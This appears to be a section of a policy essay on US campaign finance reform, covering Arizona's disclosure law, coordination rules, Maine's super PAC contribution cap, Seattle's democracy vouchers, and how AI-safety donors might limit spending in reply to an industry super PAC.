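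Faster disclosure doesn't help if the form lists another group as the donor. In 2022, 72% of Arizona voters approved a law meant to fix this. A group that spends more than $50,000 on a statewide campaign must identify the original source of gifts above $5,000, even if the money has passed through several organisations. Donors get a warning and can refuse to let a group use their money for campaigning. People who face a serious risk of physical harm can stay anonymous. A state appeals court upheld the law in 2024, and opponents took the case to Arizona's supreme court. Congress has considered a similar bill, the DISCLOSE Act, for over a decade, but the bill has never had the 60 Senate votes it needs.

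Nobody has shown that disclosure laws make people trust politics more. They would help reporters and rival campaigns, who read filings much more than voters do, but also people looking for someone to attack. Arizona's exemption covers donors who risk violence, but not those who risk a boycott, a lost job or an unfriendly tax official.

### Stricter coordination rules

On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their candidates. Super PACs and 501(c)(4) groups still may not coordinate their spending with candidates, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) explains. Skadden's *NRSC v. FEC* (2026) predicts that donors will find parties more attractive but that outside groups will remain popular. Any money that moved to parties would be easier to defend, because the law caps gifts to parties and requires them to name their donors.

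The ban on coordination has a well-known loophole. A candidate can post instructions on a public website about which voters to reach and what to tell them, often in a red box, and a super PAC can follow them without a private conversation. Gabriel Foy-Sutherland and Saurav Ghosh found more than 200 congressional candidates posting such instructions in 2022. AI-safety donors have also faced concerns about coordination. Transformer reported that a watchdog group worried that Dream NYC's ties to the Bores campaign could amount to illegal coordination.

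A stricter rule could treat an ad as coordinated if it follows such instructions or if the candidate's recent staff run the super PAC. Campaign Legal Center wants stronger rules of this kind. Brown and Martin's experiment gives them some support, since people expected less favouritism when a group had acted independently. But any rule would have to leave candidates free to publish their views. The FEC also needs four votes to open an investigation, and no more than three of its six commissioners can come from one party.

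### Maine's limit on gifts to super PACs

In November 2024, nearly 75% of Maine voters approved a cap of $5,000 a year on what a person or organisation may give a PAC for independent spending on state and local races. Federal magistrate judge Karen Wolf blocked the cap in July 2025. Palanza (2025), in *Federal Judge Blocks Maine’s New Limits on Super PAC Contributions*, quotes her conclusion that *Citizens United* "forecloses" such limits. Wolf also blocked the law's disclosure rule, which applied to every contributor, however small the contribution.

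Equal Citizens (2025), a group founded by Lawrence Lessig that is defending the law, argues that the Supreme Court has consistently allowed limits on contributions, as distinct from spending, to prevent donors from trading money for favours. A donor can promise a gift to a friendly super PAC in return for a candidate's vote, even if the super PAC's independent ads do not themselves corrupt the candidate. Prosecutors alleged something like this in 2015, when they charged Senator Robert Menendez over favours for a donor whose gifts included $600,000 to a super PAC, but the jury could not agree on a verdict.

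The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has told the appeals court that the First Amendment prohibits Maine's cap. *Federal appeals court hears arguments over Maine limits on super PACs* (Miller, 2026) reports that the court heard the case on 29 July 2026. Campaign Legal Center, which is also defending the law, lists the case as active. A win for Maine would conflict with the 2010 ruling that created super PACs, so the Supreme Court would probably make the final decision. Given the Supreme Court's June decision on party spending, the cap has perhaps a one-in-ten chance of ever taking effect.

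If it did, and other states adopted the same cap, the $65 million that Meta has put into state super PACs would have to be split into 13,000 gifts of $5,000. But the cap applies to each PAC, so a donor could spread money over many of them. A billionaire or company could also still buy unlimited ads directly, though those ads would at least carry the real buyer's name.

### Seattle's vouchers

Public funding adds money from other people rather than limiting what the rich give. Since 2017 Seattle has sent residents four $25 vouchers to give to candidates for city office. Candidates who take the vouchers must accept lower contribution and spending limits. The economists Alan Griffith and Thomas Noonen compared Seattle with similar cities and estimated that the programme raised the number of donors by about 350% and total contributions by 53%. More candidates also ran, and incumbents did worse.

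Vouchers make political giving more equal, but only to a limited extent. Fewer than one in ten eligible residents used theirs in 2021. Jennifer Heerwig and Brian McCabe found that voucher users resembled the electorate more closely than cash donors did but were still older and better off than residents as a whole. Matching what Anthropic's staff had given by March would take 8,800 residents, each giving all four vouchers.

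Vouchers are much more legally secure than Maine's cap. Washington's supreme court unanimously upheld Seattle's in 2019, the US Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal, and Seattle voters renewed the programme in 2025. But vouchers don't keep large donors out. Amazon gave nearly $1.5 million to a business group's PAC for the 2019 council races, though most of the candidates it backed lost. The city can't give a candidate extra public money when a super PAC attacks them, because the US Supreme Court struck down that kind of trigger in 2011.

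### When only one side holds back

A donor who stops spending may leave the other side's spending unopposed. The donor would probably lose little influence in general elections, where ads move few votes. The loss would be greater in open primaries, and greatest if legislators had been counting on a network to defend them.

Candidates have sometimes solved this problem by agreeing to limit outside spending on both sides. In the 2012 Massachusetts Senate race, Scott Brown and Elizabeth Warren agreed that if an outside group ran an ad to help one of them, that candidate's campaign would give half the ad's cost to a charity the other candidate chose. Outside groups mostly stayed off the air. Both campaigns were well funded, though, and a candidate with less money and one friendly super PAC would have little reason to sign.

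AI-safety donors could also announce that they will enter a race only after Leading the Future does, and will spend no more than it has. They would still keep the promise to defend legislators, but would give up the power to choose races. In New York's 12th District, the rule would have limited them to about $8 million instead of $19 million. The other side could exploit the rule by spending late, or by spending through a group the rule didn't cover.
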